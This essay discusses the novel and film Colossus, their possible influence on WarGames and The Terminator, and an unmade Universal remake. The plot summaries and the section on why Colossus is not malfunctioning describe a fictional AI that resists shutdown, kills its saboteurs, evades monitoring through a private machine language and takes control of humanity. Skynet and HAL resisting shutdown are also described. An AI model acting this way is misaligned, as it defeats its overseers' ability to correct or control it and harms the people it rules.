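# D. F. Jones's Colossus: its influence on later AI-takeover fiction, its use in writing on AI risk, and the unmade remake

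## The story of Colossus, from novel to film

*Colossus* is a 1966 science fiction novel by the British writer D. F. Jones. The United States builds a computer to run its nuclear defence, and the computer uses the missiles to make itself ruler of the world. Jones (1917–1981) served as a naval commander in the Second World War, according to his publisher's biography (Hachette, *D. F. Jones*), and *Colossus* was his first novel. Universal Pictures released a film version in 1970, now usually called *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, directed by Joseph Sargent from a script by James Bridges. The story depicts an AI takeover, in which an AI system gains lasting control over human affairs against people's will. The news magazine Time was already using similar wording when it described the film as a yarn "about a computer takeover". Viewers have since compared the film with *WarGames* and *The Terminator*,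 and Universal later planned a remake.

The title may come from the Colossus computers that Britain's wartime codebreakers used at Bletchley Park, which the general public did not hear about until the 1970s. In Reactor's *Colossus* (2026), a column for an online science fiction magazine, the novelist Kali Wallace guesses that Jones had probably heard of them and borrowed the name.

### How the machine takes over

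The novel and the film both begin with the President announcing that a machine, Colossus, now has charge of the nation's defence, and the film keeps the speech almost word for word. Kirkus Reviews (1967) quoted the novel's version, in which defence "has been the responsibility of a machine" since eight o'clock that morning; in the film, it is three o'clock. The President argues that the machine takes in more intelligence than any person could, feels no fear, hatred or envy, and cannot act unless there is a threat. Nobody can reverse the decision. Colossus lies under the Rocky Mountains with its own reactor, and in the film its designer, Charles Forbin, walks out across a drawbridge, seals the doors by remote control and floods the moat behind him with radiation. He assures the press that Colossus cannot have a new thought of its own.

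Colossus's first message reads "THERE IS ANOTHER SYSTEM". The Soviet Union has built a counterpart, Guardian, which the CIA had failed to identify. Much of what follows can be checked against *Colossus and the Singularity* (Fehlinger, 2001), which transcribed long stretches of the film's dialogue for a mailing list of technology enthusiasts. Forbin suspects a fault and orders a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds but finishes in 6.45. He tells the President that the machine's computing power has grown about 200-fold and that he has no complaints, then moves on. When Colossus orders a link to Guardian, Forbin's staff first take the message for a prank. Both governments then agree to the link, the Americans because they hope to learn about the Soviet system.

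The two computers start with the multiplication table and reach calculus in under an hour. Soon the printouts contain mathematics that nobody on Forbin's team can follow. Guardian lags at first, so Colossus slows down, and once Guardian catches up, Colossus announces an "intersystem language". The screens then fill with dense text that the people watching can't understand, and neither government can tell what secrets the machines are exchanging.

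So the President and the Soviet leader cut the link, against the advice of Forbin and of Guardian's designer, Kuprin. Colossus looks for another route through the world's communications networks, finds none, and demands the link back. When the leaders refuse, Colossus launches a missile at a Soviet oil complex and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The Americans restore their end in time for Colossus to shoot down the missile heading for Texas. The Soviets are slower, and lose the oil complex and the town beside it. Both governments then lie to the public. The Americans report that a test missile went astray, and the Soviets report a meteorite. In the novel, the computers bring down both missiles once the leaders give in, but the explosions still kill thousands.

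The rest of the story is a series of failed attempts to undo this. Forbin and Kuprin meet in secret in Rome. The machines find out and have Soviet agents kill Kuprin, whom they now consider redundant. They keep Forbin alive because he is still useful, but watch him constantly. He persuades Colossus that he needs several unobserved nights a week with a mistress, and his colleague Cleo Markham plays the part so she can carry messages to the others.

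The conspirators make two plans at these meetings. In the first, programmers slip a doctored test program into routine maintenance, hoping to overload the machine. It fails, and Colossus has the two men responsible shot, then tells Forbin during a game of chess. In the second, technicians servicing the missiles will replace the detonation triggers with fakes, one warhead at a time, over three years. Then Colossus, which by now has merged with Guardian and gained a voice, orders both arsenals re-aimed at the countries it does not yet control. The conspirators are delighted, because re-aiming gives them access to the missiles much sooner.

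Colossus has been watching all along. It has every television and radio network in the world connected to it, then introduces itself in a broadcast as the voice of World Control and offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied death". During the broadcast it detonates two of the sabotaged missiles in their silos, one in each country, as a lesson. It has already sent out designs for a much larger computer on Crete, whose half a million inhabitants will have to move. It tells Forbin that in time he will come to love it, and the film ends with his answer, "Never!"

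The novel's ending is harsher and less certain than the film's. Colossus punishes the sabotage by firing a Soviet missile at Los Angeles, and it wants its new complex built on the Isle of Wight. Forbin begs the machine to kill him. The film ends with his defiant "Never!" He makes the same vow in the novel, but the book's last word is "Never?", which leaves open whether he will give way.

The setting also differs. Jones wrote about a future "United States of North America". Dellinger's *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (2019) places all three books in the later twenty-second century, but the first novel puts the Tunguska explosion of 1908 about ninety years in the past, which suggests the 1990s. The film was also going to be set in the future, and TCM's *The Forbin Project* lists *Colossus 1980* as one of its working titles, but this was too expensive. I See Dark Theater's *Burtt, Barron,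 and Braeden* (2025), a report of a festival talk on how the crew made the film, quotes the sound designer Ben Burtt joking that "the future turned out to be expensive". The producer, Stanley Chase, moved the story to the present day, which left the production designer about a month to design everything.

Jones wrote two sequels, neither of which has been adapted for the screen. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, a sect worships Colossus. Forbin and his friends wipe its memory with help radioed from Mars, then learn that it had been preparing to defend Earth against the Martians. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians arrive and demand half of Earth's oxygen. Forbin dies destroying the machine they use to collect it, and a revived Colossus negotiates a less harsh arrangement and remains humanity's guardian.

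### Why Colossus is not malfunctioning

In its broadcast, Colossus tells the world, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," and adds that it has now done so. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Design fiction in sci-fi*, part of a blog that reviews the computer interfaces in films, takes this at face value and says the machine does exactly what its makers programmed it to do. Unlike the broadcast, short descriptions of the film often make Colossus a machine that goes wrong. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, for instance, has it developing "ambitions of its own".

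Colossus has the task of preventing war, and it reasons roughly that because governments start wars, a machine that could only advise them could never guarantee peace. A machine that controls both superpowers' missiles can guarantee peace by threatening any government that disobeys, but only while the missiles work and nobody can switch it off. Colossus therefore sees the people trying to disarm it as trying to make war possible again. Cynthia C. Scott, reviewing the film for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, writes that Colossus has to control humanity to attain world peace because humanity is where war comes from.

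The killings fit the same logic. Colossus says in the broadcast that it destroyed thousands of people to prevent the deaths of millions. Sci-fi Interfaces puts the toll of all the wars in history at between 150 million and 1 billion, and points out that for something that thinks only in numbers, a million deaths now to avert another billion would be an excellent trade. Colossus could reach that conclusion without malfunctioning or bearing a grudge. The calculation leaves out everything else that Forbin's team cared about but never thought to specify, such as people's freedom to run their own affairs.

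Fehlinger also noticed that each act of violence is a response to a human move. The missile follows the cutting of the link, Kuprin dies after the secret meeting, the programmers die after the overload attempt, and the silos explode after the sabotage. This is true of the killings, and it makes Colossus look more like a very strict deterrent, which is what the Americans ordered, than a berserk machine. But it doesn't explain the whole takeover, because nobody provokes Colossus into aiming missiles at the rest of the world or emptying Crete of its people. And the Soviets who lost the oil complex said they were already trying to reconnect Guardian, so Colossus was punishing them for being slow.

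The reading that Colossus is "just following its program" has limits. In the same broadcast, Colossus promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and to extend itself into new machines devoted to "the wider fields of truth and knowledge". Preventing war does not obviously require any of that. One could argue that hungry people fight, or that a smarter Colossus would keep the peace better, but neither argument appears in the film. The original task seems to explain how Colossus takes power and why it will not give it back, but it explains less well what Colossus means to do with that power.

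Reviewers have found it hardest to believe that anyone would build Colossus without an off switch. Moria Reviews' *Colossus* complains that Forbin seals the machine in an impenetrable bunker, apparently without having tested it or even turned it on before. The novel's reason is that safeguards would have made Colossus vulnerable, which SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* calls plausible but not great. The reason has some merit, because a spy might reach any off switch that the President could reach, and the Soviets would not be deterred by a machine they could disable. But leaving out the switch also means that the Americans can't control Colossus.

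Wallace, in the Reactor column, thinks the usual talk of a "rogue" AI misses the point for a different reason. The President says he is glad to be rid of decisions about nuclear weapons. Wallace reads the film as mainly about leaders who want to keep the power to destroy but escape the blame for using it, and thinks the project is a bad idea even before Colossus disobeys anyone. This is compatible with the other reading. The leaders hand over the decision for good because they do not want it, and the machine then carries out the task they gave it.

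Forbin partly recognizes this. In the novel, by Dellinger's account, a colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, and Forbin replies that it should be required reading for everyone else. In the film, slightly drunk after the executions, he says instead that scientists should be required to read it.

### A flop that stayed in circulation

Very few people saw the film when it came out. Fehlinger reports that Universal's executives disliked its grim tone and held it back for a year. He gives no source, but the story would fit the 1969 date that some reference works give. The film opened at a single New York cinema in May 1970 as *The Forbin Project*, with no publicity, and took $7,473 in its first week. Universal withdrew it and tried again in Los Angeles in August under the longer title. In October it played on 37 screens in New York and took about $150,000, which was disappointing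 even though the film ranked seventh in the country.

*Variety* put the film's box-office total at that point at $308,828, against a budget of $2 million. That figure covers only the cinemas the trade paper tracked, so the real total must have been somewhat higher, but probably not by enough to close the gap. The film had no major star because Chase wanted a lead whom audiences did not already associate with other roles. He cast Eric Braeden, who until then had mostly played German officers on television.

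Reviews were mostly favorable. Vincent Canby of the *New York Times* thought the film was no *Dr. Strangelove* but "full of surprising moments of humor and intelligence", and *Time* praised its suspense and rigorous plotting. Tom Milne of *Time Out*, whose verdict appears on the film's Rotten Tomatoes page, liked the beginning but thought the script then became too cautious and was padded with comic relief.

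Science fiction fans kept some memory of the film alive, though their early support was limited. It was nominated for the 1971 Hugo Award for Best Dramatic Presentation, which fans vote on, but The Hugo Awards' *1971 Hugo Awards* lists no winner that year. According to Fancyclopedia's *1971 Best Dramatic Presentation Hugo*, "No Award" beat every nominee on the first ballot, and the most popular nominee was a rock album, *Blows Against the Empire*. The film received stronger recognition in 1980, when the specialist magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the best of the decade, behind *The Exorcist*. The magazine's editor, Frederick S. Clarke, called the film "a superb adaptation".

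By then people were seeing the film on television, sometimes with scenes cut. Moria Reviews describes a "butchered" print on the Sci-Fi Channel that lacked the scene in which Forbin and Colossus negotiate over his nights with Markham. TCM dates the first American video release to 7 April 1988, when a tape cost $59.99. A laserdisc followed in 1997 and a DVD in 2004, but the DVD cropped the sides of the widescreen picture. A restored widescreen Blu-ray did not come out until 2018.

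In March 2023 someone posted a video asking why the film had disappeared from all streaming platforms, and people on message boards began to theorise that somebody was suppressing it because it warned about AI. Wallace writes in Reactor that old films come and go as streaming licences expire, and that this one has never been completely unavailable.

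## Influence on WarGames and The Terminator

Critics often call *Colossus* the forerunner of *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984). The film version was being shown on television by about 1980, so anyone writing a film about a military computer in the next few years had a fair chance of having seen it. In *WarGames*, a teenage hacker named David Lightman gets into WOPR, a military computer also called Joshua, and nearly sets off a nuclear war by starting what he thinks is a video game. In *The Terminator*, a defence network called Skynet has turned on humanity and killed most of it, and it sends a robot back in time to kill the mother of the man who is about to defeat it.

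*Colossus* came before these films, but it is much harder to show that their makers borrowed from it. The BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* calls Colossus "a proto-Skynet", which describes a resemblance. Weiss, in *Eric Braeden on How Colossus*, goes further and writes that the film inspired up-and-coming directors such as James Cameron, who made *The Terminator*. Keith Roysdon, in CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026), writes that Ultron, the villainous AI of a 2015 Marvel film, must have learned everything he knew from Colossus, "or perhaps from HAL", the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968).

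Roysdon is joking, but HAL does make it hard to infer influence from resemblance alone. A screenwriter in 1980 who wanted a dangerous computer could have copied HAL, which was far more famous than Colossus. An anniversary essay on *The Terminator* in Stuff compares Skynet with HAL and traces the film back to *Frankenstein*.

### How WarGames got its computer

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes first conceived *WarGames* as a story about a scientist and his successor, not about a computer. Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames*, which draws on the DVD commentary and other interviews, traces the idea to a television documentary featuring Stephen Hawking. Lasker was struck by the thought that Hawking might one day solve the mysteries of the universe and be unable to tell anyone because of his illness. Hawking would need a successor, and Lasker imagined a juvenile delinquent who was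 too clever for his surroundings. The project was called *The Genius*.

Parkes gave much the same account to MovieWeb in 2008. He had separately been thinking about a boy whose family couldn't cope with his intelligence, and the two men combined their ideas. The interviewer asked whether they had been interested in computers when they were younger, and Parkes answered, "No, no, no, not at all."

Computers entered the story of *WarGames* through the writers' research, which began in 1979. At the Stanford Research Institute, the futurist Peter Schwartz pointed out how much bright children playing computer games had in common with the adults who watched radar and missile displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. David Scott Lewis, a young hacker who advised the writers, gives a different account in a *Q&A* with the computer security company Duo. He says that he met them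 in about 1978 or 1979, when their hero was still a science fair winner, and that what he told them about his hobby gave the story its new direction. Lewis also says he was the model for Lightman "more than anyone else by far", whereas Parkes told MovieWeb that the character combined several young enthusiasts.

On either account, the writers got the idea for their computer by talking to people who used computers, so it matters little here which account is right. They also toured NORAD's headquarters. Its commander took them to a bar, where they summed up their script for him as "machines are taking over". He agreed heartily and said he slept well knowing that he was in charge. On another day, Parkes wondered aloud whether anyone would believe that a boy with a computer game could fool the entire US military. By Lasker's account, he then turned on the news and heard that the United States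 had briefly believed it was under Soviet attack because somebody had left a simulation tape in a machine.

None of these accounts mentions *Colossus*. The omission matters because the film-makers did talk about other films. Martin Brest, the first director, dropped the scientist's wheelchair because he thought it would remind audiences of *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about nuclear war. John Badham, who replaced Brest after twelve days of shooting, warned in an interview quoted by TCM that people who delegate authority to computers are abdicating it. His warning could easily describe *Colossus*, but he compared his film to *The China Syndrome* (1979), about an accident at a nuclear power plant.

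Lewis told Duo that *WarGames* was the first film to show AI in its own time instead of in the future, but the film of *Colossus* had done this in 1970. He probably did not have *Colossus* in mind, although he advised on hacking and did not write the script.

*Colossus* could still have had some influence despite this silence. People usually ask the makers of *WarGames* about hackers, and *The Genius* explains where the boy and the scientist came from better than it explains why the Pentagon hands its missiles to a machine, which is the part most like *Colossus*. Parkes remembers explaining to the actor Dabney Coleman why Coleman's character wants to take people "out of the loop", but not where the idea came from. Several other writers also worked on the script, and Badham thought the version he inherited was too long and had too many contributors. Any of these writers could have seen *Colossus*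 and used a piece of it without Lasker or Parkes knowing.

### Cameron, Braeden and "Never!"

Eric Braeden, who played Forbin, gave an account suggesting that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, knew *Colossus*. Braeden had a small part as John Jacob Astor in Cameron's *Titanic* (1997). He told Weiss that just after he finished a scene with Leonardo DiCaprio, Cameron said "Never!" to him. Braeden took this as criticism of the scene until Cameron asked if he remembered the last word in *Colossus*.

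Braeden has told versions of this story for years. Gross's *RetroVision* magazine interview, *Dr. Forbin, I Presume?*, places the moment during the sinking of the ship. The List's *The Young And The Restless' Eric Braeden Recalls A Titanic Moment* adds that Braeden learned early that Cameron wanted him for the part because of *Colossus*. In AceShowbiz's more cautious retelling, the audition was so short that Braeden later wondered whether it had been necessary, given that Cameron was already a fan.

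All four accounts come from Braeden, and an actor might enjoy telling a story in which a famous director admires one of his old films. But the versions differ little, and the central detail is believable, because somebody who only vaguely remembered the film would be unlikely to quote its last word to its star. It seems reasonable to accept that Cameron knew *Colossus* well by the time he made *Titanic*. Braeden isn't quoted as claiming more than that. He told Weiss that Cameron "was a big fan of Colossus", and Weiss added that the film had inspired Cameron.

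Cameron's account of the origin of *The Terminator* is detailed and fairly consistent. In BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, he says that he had a fever in a cheap guesthouse in Rome in 1981 and dreamed of a chrome skeleton coming out of a fire. When he woke up, he used the hotel's stationery to sketch the skeleton cut in half at the waist and dragging itself across the floor with a kitchen knife. The sketch became the film's finale almost exactly, without the knife. He says the character owes as much to Michael Myers, the killer in *Halloween*, as to the android Roy Batty in *Blade Runner* or the robot gunslinger in *Westworld*. In Hewitt's *James Cameron*, a 2024 interview for *Empire* magazine, Cameron calls the film "just a science-fiction version of Halloween".

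Cameron gave a more practical explanation of the plot in *James Cameron Terminator 2*, an interview with the screenwriting teacher Syd Field. He expected to raise at most $3 or $4 million, so he had to set the story in the present, with a single element from the future. He liked robots, and time travel was a cheap way to bring one to present-day Los Angeles. He then looked for the most extreme example of a person's present actions deciding the future, which led him to a nuclear war and a nineteen-year-old waitress.

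Cameron does not mention *Colossus* in any of these three interviews. But the interviews are almost entirely about the robot, and *Colossus* has no robot. Skynet is a small part of the first film, and the BBC article points out that characters say its name only twice. In the interview with Field, the machines are already "in charge of the future" when the plot begins, and Cameron doesn't say how he decided that a defence computer had put them there. His accounts are therefore good evidence that the Terminator itself came from somewhere other than *Colossus*, but much weaker evidence that Skynet did.

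Skynet could have come from *Colossus*, but Cameron's being a fan doesn't prove that it did. He would have to have seen the film before he wrote his script in the early 1980s, and Braeden's story shows only that he had seen it by the mid-1990s. An earlier viewing is easy to believe, since Cameron turned sixteen in the year the film came out and it was on television afterwards. It is harder to establish that he took something from *Colossus* that he could not just as easily have found elsewhere. In *Jim and Arnold Talk Terminator Evolution in James Cameron’s Story of Science Fiction* (2018), a transcript on the site TheTerminatorFans.com, Arnold Schwarzenegger says that Cameron has read just about every science fiction book, and Cameron replies, "Pretty much every one." Someone who had read that widely would have known many other stories about machines that get out of hand.

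### How alike the three machines are

If nobody has said that they borrowed from *Colossus*, the only evidence left is the stories themselves. Borrowing would be more plausible if the later films shared an unusual, specific detail with *Colossus*, not just its general subject.

| | Colossus | WOPR | Skynet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hands over control | The US President, permanently | Defence officials, at the urging of John McKittrick, who looks after the computer | The US government, which trusts it with the whole defence system |
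| The machine's aim | To prevent war, which it does by ruling | To win what it treats as a game | To exterminate people, as a threat (1984) or because they tried to switch it off (1991) |
| Rival machine | Guardian, with which it merges | None | None |
| How it ends | It rules the world | It learns that nobody can win, and stops | People are close to defeating it in 2029, so it attacks the past |

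In all three stories, Americans give a computer control of their nuclear weapons because they expect it to do the job better than people. The computers use that control differently. Colossus kills thousands, but it rules by threat and so needs people left alive to obey it. Skynet makes no threats. According to the soldier who describes it in the first film, it decides in "a microsecond" to exterminate the human race. WOPR is dangerous because it can't tell a simulated war from a real one, not because it wants to rule or exterminate people. Lightman stops it by having it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner.

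The ending of *WarGames* is almost the reverse of the ending of *Colossus*. Forbin's colleagues also try to stop their machine by feeding it something it can't handle, but it has them shot. One could read *WarGames* as a cheerful answer to the older film. That reading works well, but the ending is not evidence that the film's writers knew of *Colossus*.

Neither film uses the most unusual idea in *Colossus*, the alliance between the American and Soviet computers. WOPR has no Soviet counterpart, and Skynet has none in either of Cameron's films. This seems to me the best argument against direct borrowing, because someone copying *Colossus* would have had to leave out its best twist and keep only the parts that other stories already had.

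*Colossus* most closely resembles *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), although critics usually have the first film in mind. In the first film, the soldier says only that Skynet was new, powerful and "hooked into everything", and that it came to see all people as a threat. In the sequel, the government removes human decisions from strategic defence, Skynet learns faster and faster, and its operators panic and try to shut it down. It then launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russians will fire back at the United States. Colossus, too, grows far more powerful than its makers planned and launches a missile when they try to cut a connection. The BBC article notes that the two versions of Skynet contradict each other, since the first overinterprets its job and the second is trying to save itself.

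If Cameron took anything from *Colossus*, it is more likely to appear in the added history than in the first film. But *2001* is also a possible source for that history, since HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. The BBC article interprets the Terminator's red eyes as a homage to HAL and says *2001* led Cameron to filmmaking.

According to the BBC article, the AI historian Daniel Crevier contrasted the HAL scenario, in which a badly programmed computer goes wrong, with the Colossus scenario, in which a computer becomes a godlike new form of life. These categories are useful for comparing the stories, but they don't show that one writer read another, since filmmakers with the same worries can make films of the same type.

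### Older sources for the same ideas

People were already worrying in the early 1960s about machines that could start a nuclear war, and by the time Jones published *Colossus* in 1966, the idea of an automatic deterrent without an off switch was famous. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine" that could destroy all human life, connected to a computer that would set it off if enough bombs fell on the United States. Kahn used it to show where the logic of deterrence leads, and did not recommend building one. *Dr. Strangelove* then gave such a machine to the Soviets, and nobody in the film can switch it off.

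*WarGames* has a version of this too. When a general asks why they can't just unplug WOPR, he learns that the computers in the missile silos would treat the shutdown as a sign that NORAD had been destroyed, and would launch. The scene resembles *Dr. Strangelove* as much as *Colossus*, and Brest's worry about the wheelchair shows that the filmmakers were thinking about *Dr. Strangelove*.

Real defence computing accounts for other similarities. Colossus lies under the Rocky Mountains, and the later scenes of *WarGames* take place inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD had its headquarters there, in a complex it moved into the year Jones's novel came out. Lasker and Parkes had been inside the mountain, so they did not need to take the setting from Jones.

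Grasso (2016), in *Falken's Maze*, traces much of the rest of *WarGames* to real history. After the Second World War, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, used game theory (the mathematics of decisions that depend on what an opponent does) to think about nuclear war. They also ran war games and used computers to help with the calculations. Some of the first AI programs learned by playing games. WOPR combines all of this in one machine. Grasso's history explains why a computer in charge of nuclear missiles would be playing games, which *Colossus* can't explain. Schwartz, the futurist whom the writers consulted, planned scenarios at the Stanford Research Institute and knew this world first-hand.

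Cameron mentions no comparable research, but he shared the common fear of nuclear war. He told the BFI that it had seemed likely to him, given enough time, and that the people around him seemed delusional for carrying on as if the threat didn't exist.

The credits of *The Terminator* acknowledge the works of one earlier writer, Harlan Ellison. Ellison complained that the film resembled "Soldier", a 1964 episode of the television series *The Outer Limits* that he had adapted from his own short story. In the episode, a soldier from a distant future war is thrown back to the present day, and an enemy soldier follows him. Orion, the film's distributor, settled with Ellison for an undisclosed sum and added the acknowledgement. Cameron objected to the settlement.

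A settlement isn't proof of borrowing either, since companies often pay to avoid a trial. But the complaint cited a particular work and a particular similarity, and no one has made as specific a case for *Colossus*. The complaint also concerned the soldiers and the time travel, not the computer. Cameron freely names *Westworld*, *Halloween* and *Blade Runner* as sources, so it seems unlikely that the dispute taught him to keep quiet about them.

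Ellison wrote about a computer much like Skynet, although his complaint was not about that story. In "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a computer to run a world war. The computers become a single machine called AM, which kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. AM merges with its rivals as Colossus does and exterminates people as Skynet does. A critic going by resemblance alone could treat Ellison's story as a link between the two, but Ellison, Jones and Cameron may all have been responding to the same news.

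## The Universal remake linked to Ron Howard

In 2007, Universal set out to remake *Colossus* with Imagine Entertainment, the production company of director Ron Howard and producer Brian Grazer. *Variety* described the original film as a forerunner of *The Terminator*. Over the next six years, three writers worked on the project and Will Smith joined as its star, but the remake was never made.

Nearly everything known about the remake comes from four short trade reports, two in *Variety*, one in Deadline and one in *The Hollywood Reporter*. Many other sites repeated them, often adding guesses, so a widely repeated claim may still have only one source. This matters most for claims about Howard, whose role differs in each report even though the project is often called his remake.

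| Date | Writer | Howard | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | Jason Rothenberg | Potential director | Not yet linked |
| October 2010 | Rothenberg | Attached to direct | Attached to star |
| July 2011 | Blake Masters | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| March 2013 | Ed Solomon | Producer; reports differ on whether he would also direct | Attached to star |

### A "potential directing vehicle"

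News of the remake came out in the third week of April 2007, and AceShowbiz (2007) had repeated it by the 20th. Dark Horizons' *Howard Under The Colossus Shadow*, citing *Variety*, reported that Universal and Imagine would remake the film as "a potential directing vehicle for Ron Howard". Grazer would produce, Rothenberg would write the script, and the title would be simply *Colossus*.

The Movie Blog soon left out the word "potential" in its headline, *Ron Howard To Direct Colossus*, though it quoted *Variety*'s cautious sentence directly below. *Grazer Producing ‘Colossus’ Remake* was more sceptical. It complained about repeated news of films that directors "might" make, and pointed out that Howard already had *Angels & Demons* lined up.

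According to Dark Horizons, Rothenberg's script would start from the original's premise and bring in Jones's two sequels to create "a much broader film premise". The announcement doesn't seem to have specified which parts of the sequels he would use, and they contain some odd material, including a sect that worships Colossus and an invasion from Mars. The sequels may have appealed partly because they continue the story. The 1970 film ends with Colossus in charge, which is bleak for an expensive studio picture, but in the second novel people overthrow the machine.

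### Will Smith and the "contemporary Frankenstein story"

Then nothing happened in public for three and a half years. The Playlist said in *Will Smith Attached To Ron Howard’s Sci-Fi ‘The Forbin Project’* that it had assumed the project was dead, particularly after the thriller *Eagle Eye* (2008) used a similar premise.

In October 2010, Deadline reported that Rothenberg had been hired to write a film of *The Twilight Zone* for Leonardo DiCaprio's production company. Gross (2010), in *Colossus Remake & Twilight Zone Movie Share a Writer*, quotes the story's passing mention of *Colossus*, which says that Howard "is attached to direct" and that Smith is attached to "a contemporary Frankenstein story". Gross took this to mean that Rothenberg had just landed both jobs, but Rothenberg had been on *Colossus* since 2007.

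"Attached" sounds firmer than "potential" and probably means that Howard's interest had grown, but the film trade uses the word for any director or actor linked to a project, often without a binding commitment. In 2011 alone, reports had Howard directing three other films that he never directed: a spy story called *Amnesty*, a film of the comic strip *Spy vs. Spy* and an adaptation of Jon Krakauer's book *Under the Banner of Heaven*. Deadline's sentence was also background about a writer in a story about a different film, which is weaker evidence than an announcement by Universal would have been.

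The sentence did not name Smith's part either. The Playlist wrote that it was "presumably Dr. Forbin", and CinemaBlend's *Will Smith's Robot is Taking Over The World In The Forbin Project* reported that Smith was on board "in some capacity" to play Forbin. The guess was reasonable, and the 2013 reports name the part without hedging.

Deadline also gave the only description of the planned story from this period. The film would follow a "misunderstood genius" who gains power over the world through the first computer with a mind of its own. Forbin gains no power in the 1970 film, so if the description was accurate, Rothenberg had changed the story a good deal, perhaps by letting the designer share in the machine's rule or profit from it. But this inference rests on one phrase, which somebody may have written without much thought.

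SlashFilm's *Will Smith Attached To Star In Ron Howard's Remake Of 'Colossus'* thought the dated technology and Cold War themes made the material ripe for an update, but considered Howard an odd choice, since his only science fiction film was the warm-hearted *Cocoon*. Smith had already starred in *I, Robot* and *I Am Legend*, which SlashFilm found conventional. It hadn't seen a script, but it expected *Colossus* to be conventional too because of the casting.

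### A new writer, and no word of Howard or Smith

In July 2011 Universal hired Blake Masters, who had written for the television series *Brotherhood* and *Law & Order: LA*, to rewrite Rothenberg's script. *Variety*'s report named Grazer as producer and did not mention Howard or Smith.

Other sites interpreted the omission differently. SlashFilm's *Blake Masters Rewriting 'Colossus'* described the two men only as "once attached". The Playlist's *Blake Masters To Rewrite ‘Colossus’ Remake for Universal* presumed that both had moved on, because Howard was about to make *Rush* and Smith was finishing *Men in Black III* before starting a film with M. Night Shyamalan. Uproxx thought Howard might still be involved, since Grazer was his business partner. None of these sites had new information about either man. The Playlist's reasoning was sensible but not conclusive, since the remake had no start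 date and both men could have stayed attached while making other films. In 2013 Smith was still attached, or attached again.

SlashFilm also noted that Universal turned down *The Dark Tower*, another film Howard and Grazer were trying to make at Imagine, on the same day, and wondered whether this was a coincidence. The studio may have revived a cheaper or simpler Imagine project to make up for the one it had refused, but nobody involved seems to have said so.

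A plot summary also began to circulate in 2011, and it could describe either the remake or the original film. In it, a genius builds a supercomputer to run American defence, the Russians turn out to have a similar one, and the two countries must cooperate before the machines seize their missiles. SlashFilm presented this as Masters's "new take", while Dark Horizons' *Colossus, “Man of Steel” Get Re-Writes* gave almost the same summary as the plot of the original. It fits the original poorly, because Colossus has charge of the American missiles from the beginning of that film. The summary may describe the remake, or its writer may have misremembered the old film, so it isn't reliable evidence of what Masters was writing.

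*Variety* did not know whether the remake would take place during the Cold War or in the present, and SlashFilm suggested that a Chinese computer could easily replace the Russian one. FilmBuffOnline's *COLOSSUS Gets A New Writer* (2011) left open whether Masters would keep Rothenberg's material from the sequels or go back to the first novel.

### Howard as producer

The last reported progress was in March 2013, when *The Hollywood Reporter* wrote that Universal had hired Ed Solomon to rework the script. Solomon had written *Men in Black*, one of Smith's biggest hits, and co-written the *Bill & Ted* comedies. Movies.ie, relaying the report, lists Howard, Grazer, Erica Huggins and David J. Collins as producers and says two Universal executives were overseeing the film. White's *Will Smith Finds New Colossus Writer* adds that Smith would produce as well as star, but Movies.ie doesn't list him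 as a producer.

Howard was a producer by this point, but it is unclear whether he still meant to direct. The A.V. Club's *Will Smith is still planning on remaking Colossus* called him a producer, "though possibly no longer as director". Blavity wrote that he had "long been attached to direct". He could have been both, as directors often produce their own films.

Channel 4's *Production biographies for The 100*, a slightly later press release for the television series that Rothenberg went on to create, describes *Colossus* as Rothenberg's script, with Smith attached to star and Howard still "attached to direct". Although the series began in 2014, the description is probably an old line from Rothenberg's list of credits rather than evidence that Howard had stayed on or come back. The biography mentions neither Masters nor Solomon, and a press office has little reason to remove names as famous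 as Smith's and Howard's from a writer's biography.

White reported that Universal was keeping the new plot "under wraps" and guessed that it would have a contemporary setting. Screen Rant's *‘Men in Black’ Screenwriter Rescues Will Smith Vehicle ‘Colossus’* said that the details of the earlier scripts were secret too. It also said that Solomon was ending six years of inactivity on the project, which can't be right, because Universal had hired Masters less than two years before.

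Gizmodo gave more detail, describing a film about a supercomputer that has taken over the world, with Forbin as "the only hope to end Colossus' reign". This would have been a large change from the 1970 film, in which Forbin's side loses, and it would fit a script that drew on the second novel. But Gizmodo also considered this much like the original, so it may have been loosely describing the old film rather than reporting news about the new one.

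FilmBuffOnline worried about the choice of Solomon because it saw only comedies among his credits and considered the novel and the first film serious thrillers "without a trace of levity". That description is unfair to the first film, since Canby praised its humour and Milne thought it had too much.

### No progress since 2013

No later progress is on record. Weiss, writing after the 2023 Hollywood strikes, gave Solomon's hiring as the last update. Gunning (June 2026) wrote in *You Probably Haven't Seen This 1970s Sci-Fi Masterpiece* that the project "fell through". Universal does not seem to have announced a cancellation, so Gunning was probably describing thirteen years of silence rather than reporting a decision.

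Two European articles followed within days but add little independent support. *Niedocenione arcydzieło science fiction sprzed 56 lat* (Krajewski, 2026), published on a Polish games site, cites Gunning's article as its source. *Ce thriller SF oublié sur l’IA a failli revenir avec Will Smith* (Fromentin, 2026) gives much the same account in French. Both place the start of the project after the success of *I Am Legend*, but that film opened eight months after the April 2007 announcement.

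Both also give reasons why a revival is unlikely. Krajewski thinks AI is developing so fast that the story would have to be thoroughly rebuilt to avoid seeming out of date, and Fromentin fears that reality would overtake a new version before it came out. Both add that Smith is busy with a sequel to *I Am Legend*. These are their own opinions about a film in 2026, and they don't explain why Universal failed to make one in 2008 or 2014.

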